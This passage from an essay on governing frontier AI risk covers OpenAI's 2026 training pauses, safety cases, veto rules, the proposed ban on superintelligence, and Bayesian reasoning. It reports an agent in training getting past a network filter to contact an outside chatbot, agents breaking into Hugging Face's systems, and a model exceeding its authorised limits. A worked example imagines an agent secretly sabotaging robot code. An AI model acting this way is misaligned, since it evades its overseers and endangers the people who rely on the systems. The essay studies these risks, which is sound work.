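OpenAI had to apply rules of this kind several times in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This form of training rewards a model for doing well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company wanted to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, partly to collect "more evidence of alignment", meaning that its models act as people intend. It later reported that it had restarted this run on 28 August.

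In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, except for some work without tools. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI also withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained more generally that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

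The reasons OpenAI gave were unexpected behaviour and unfinished safeguards, rather than an estimate of p. Engineers can act on such reasons more easily than on a probability. They can fix a network filter that failed, whereas learning that p is 2% doesn't identify anything to fix. But fixing the filter doesn't show how many similar faults remain. OpenAI also sets its own standards and decides when it has met them, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a pause ended because the system had become safe enough or because the delay had become too expensive.

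OpenAI has since proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The proposal covers all developers because a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI suggests that the first check cover how well people can monitor a model. It does not specify where the limit should be or how a developer would pass the check, which are the hardest parts to agree on.

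### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. An AI developer would write down a claim, such as "this system can't leave its test environment", then the evidence for it and the reasons to doubt it.

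On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making something similar compulsory. Developers would have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star" for OpenAI, which doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

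Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, describes the procedure. The case has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. A colleague outside the team that wrote the case then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If an urgent safety alert goes unanswered for too long, training stops automatically.

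If three reviewers each have a 20% chance of objecting to a typical run and judge independently, a majority vote would stop about 10% of runs, while a veto by any one of them would stop about 49%. Like maxmin, the veto rule lets the most pessimistic estimate decide. It protects people less if the reviewers all work for the same company and share the same hopes for the model, because they tend to overlook the same problems.

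A case can also look good without anybody understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that people under time pressure will approve documents that an AI has written. They propose that the decision-maker show that she can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. She should also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anybody.

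### The call for prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a much stricter proposal. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for developing it and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably.

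OpenAI's rules let the company's own leaders decide whether its case is good enough, whereas the ban would also require the developer to convince scientists she doesn't employ and members of the public who would share the losses. The requirement of public support doesn't depend on p. Even a developer who correctly put the risk at 0.1% might have no right to impose it on people who had refused it, and her expected-utility calculation doesn't include their consent.

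The condition about scientists does involve probabilities, since they have to judge how safe is safe enough. Suppose "broad consensus" means that nine in ten experts put the risk below 1%. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, which is far from such a consensus, though they were forecasting AI in general and not a single launch. A minority of pessimists could keep the ban in place for decades, which people who think p is high will regard as an advantage.

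A ban also changes the danger of waiting. Neither company in the earlier race to launch would have to rush if both obeyed the ban, but it would make things worse if only the more careful one did. Bostrom argues that safety research progresses fastest once developers can study a finished system, so scientists might never reach a consensus about a system that nobody is allowed to build. The ban's supporters could answer that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems first, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

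### Do these rules hide probabilities?

A Bayesian will suspect that anyone who follows these rules is making unstated judgements of probability and value. A developer who calls a future plausible, a step reversible or a risk acceptable has made such a judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) comes close to saying this, since it equates "safe enough" with "does not pose unacceptable risk". *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a developer's similarly worded commitment to explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels".

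OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities, but it didn't say how probable this was. Suppose the controls reduce the developer's utility by 0.02 but, if the model has those abilities, also lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which adds 1 to her utility. The controls are then worthwhile if her credence that the model has the abilities is above 2%. If they reduce her utility by 0.5 instead, her credence has to be above 50%. Whoever decided that "might" was enough was therefore judging both how probable the abilities were and how much utility the controls would lose, as the Bayesian suspects.

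But that judgement was easier than estimating p. People with credences of 5% and 60% would make the same decision about the cheaper controls, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. A rule can be useful because it identifies decisions for which a very rough probability is good enough. Launching is different because people's estimates of p fall on both sides of the threshold.

Barrett and colleagues gave an example of a safety case for an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people, and which wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. The danger is that the agent might secretly sabotage the code. One claim in the safety case is that the company could take the agent out of service in time. Barrett and colleagues raised three challenges to this claim: the company may be slow to respond after it detects a problem, the agent may become more capable while the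 case is still in force, and bad code may already be in robots that customers are using.

Suppose the company ships new code every 14 days and takes 5 days to discover sabotage. If the agent is equally likely to act at any time, the bad code will reach customers before anyone notices in 5 out of 14 cases, or about 36%. Here too, the Bayesian is right that reviewers can't decide whether this is acceptable without some idea of how likely the agent is to sabotage the code and how badly the robots could hurt people. The method that Barrett and colleagues use even includes assessing the remaining risk and how confident people are in the argument.

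The company could also hold all new code for five days before shipping it. This would close the gap whether the agent sabotages one change in a hundred or one in a million, so nobody would have to estimate the rate. Working through the case led Barrett and colleagues to change the system as well as the argument for its safety. They might not have changed the system if they had only estimated p by multiplying 36% by a guess.

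The developer has no such simple repair for a self-modifying AI. The challenge about growing capability is the most serious for her, because the system may become more capable than the case assumes soon after she approves it. Barrett and colleagues also tried their method on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that it may be useful to know that people can't understand a highly advanced AI. This could give the developer a reason to wait without calculating anything. A Bayesian would ask her whether a system she doesn't understand has more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which many people would find easier to answer than what the exact chance is.
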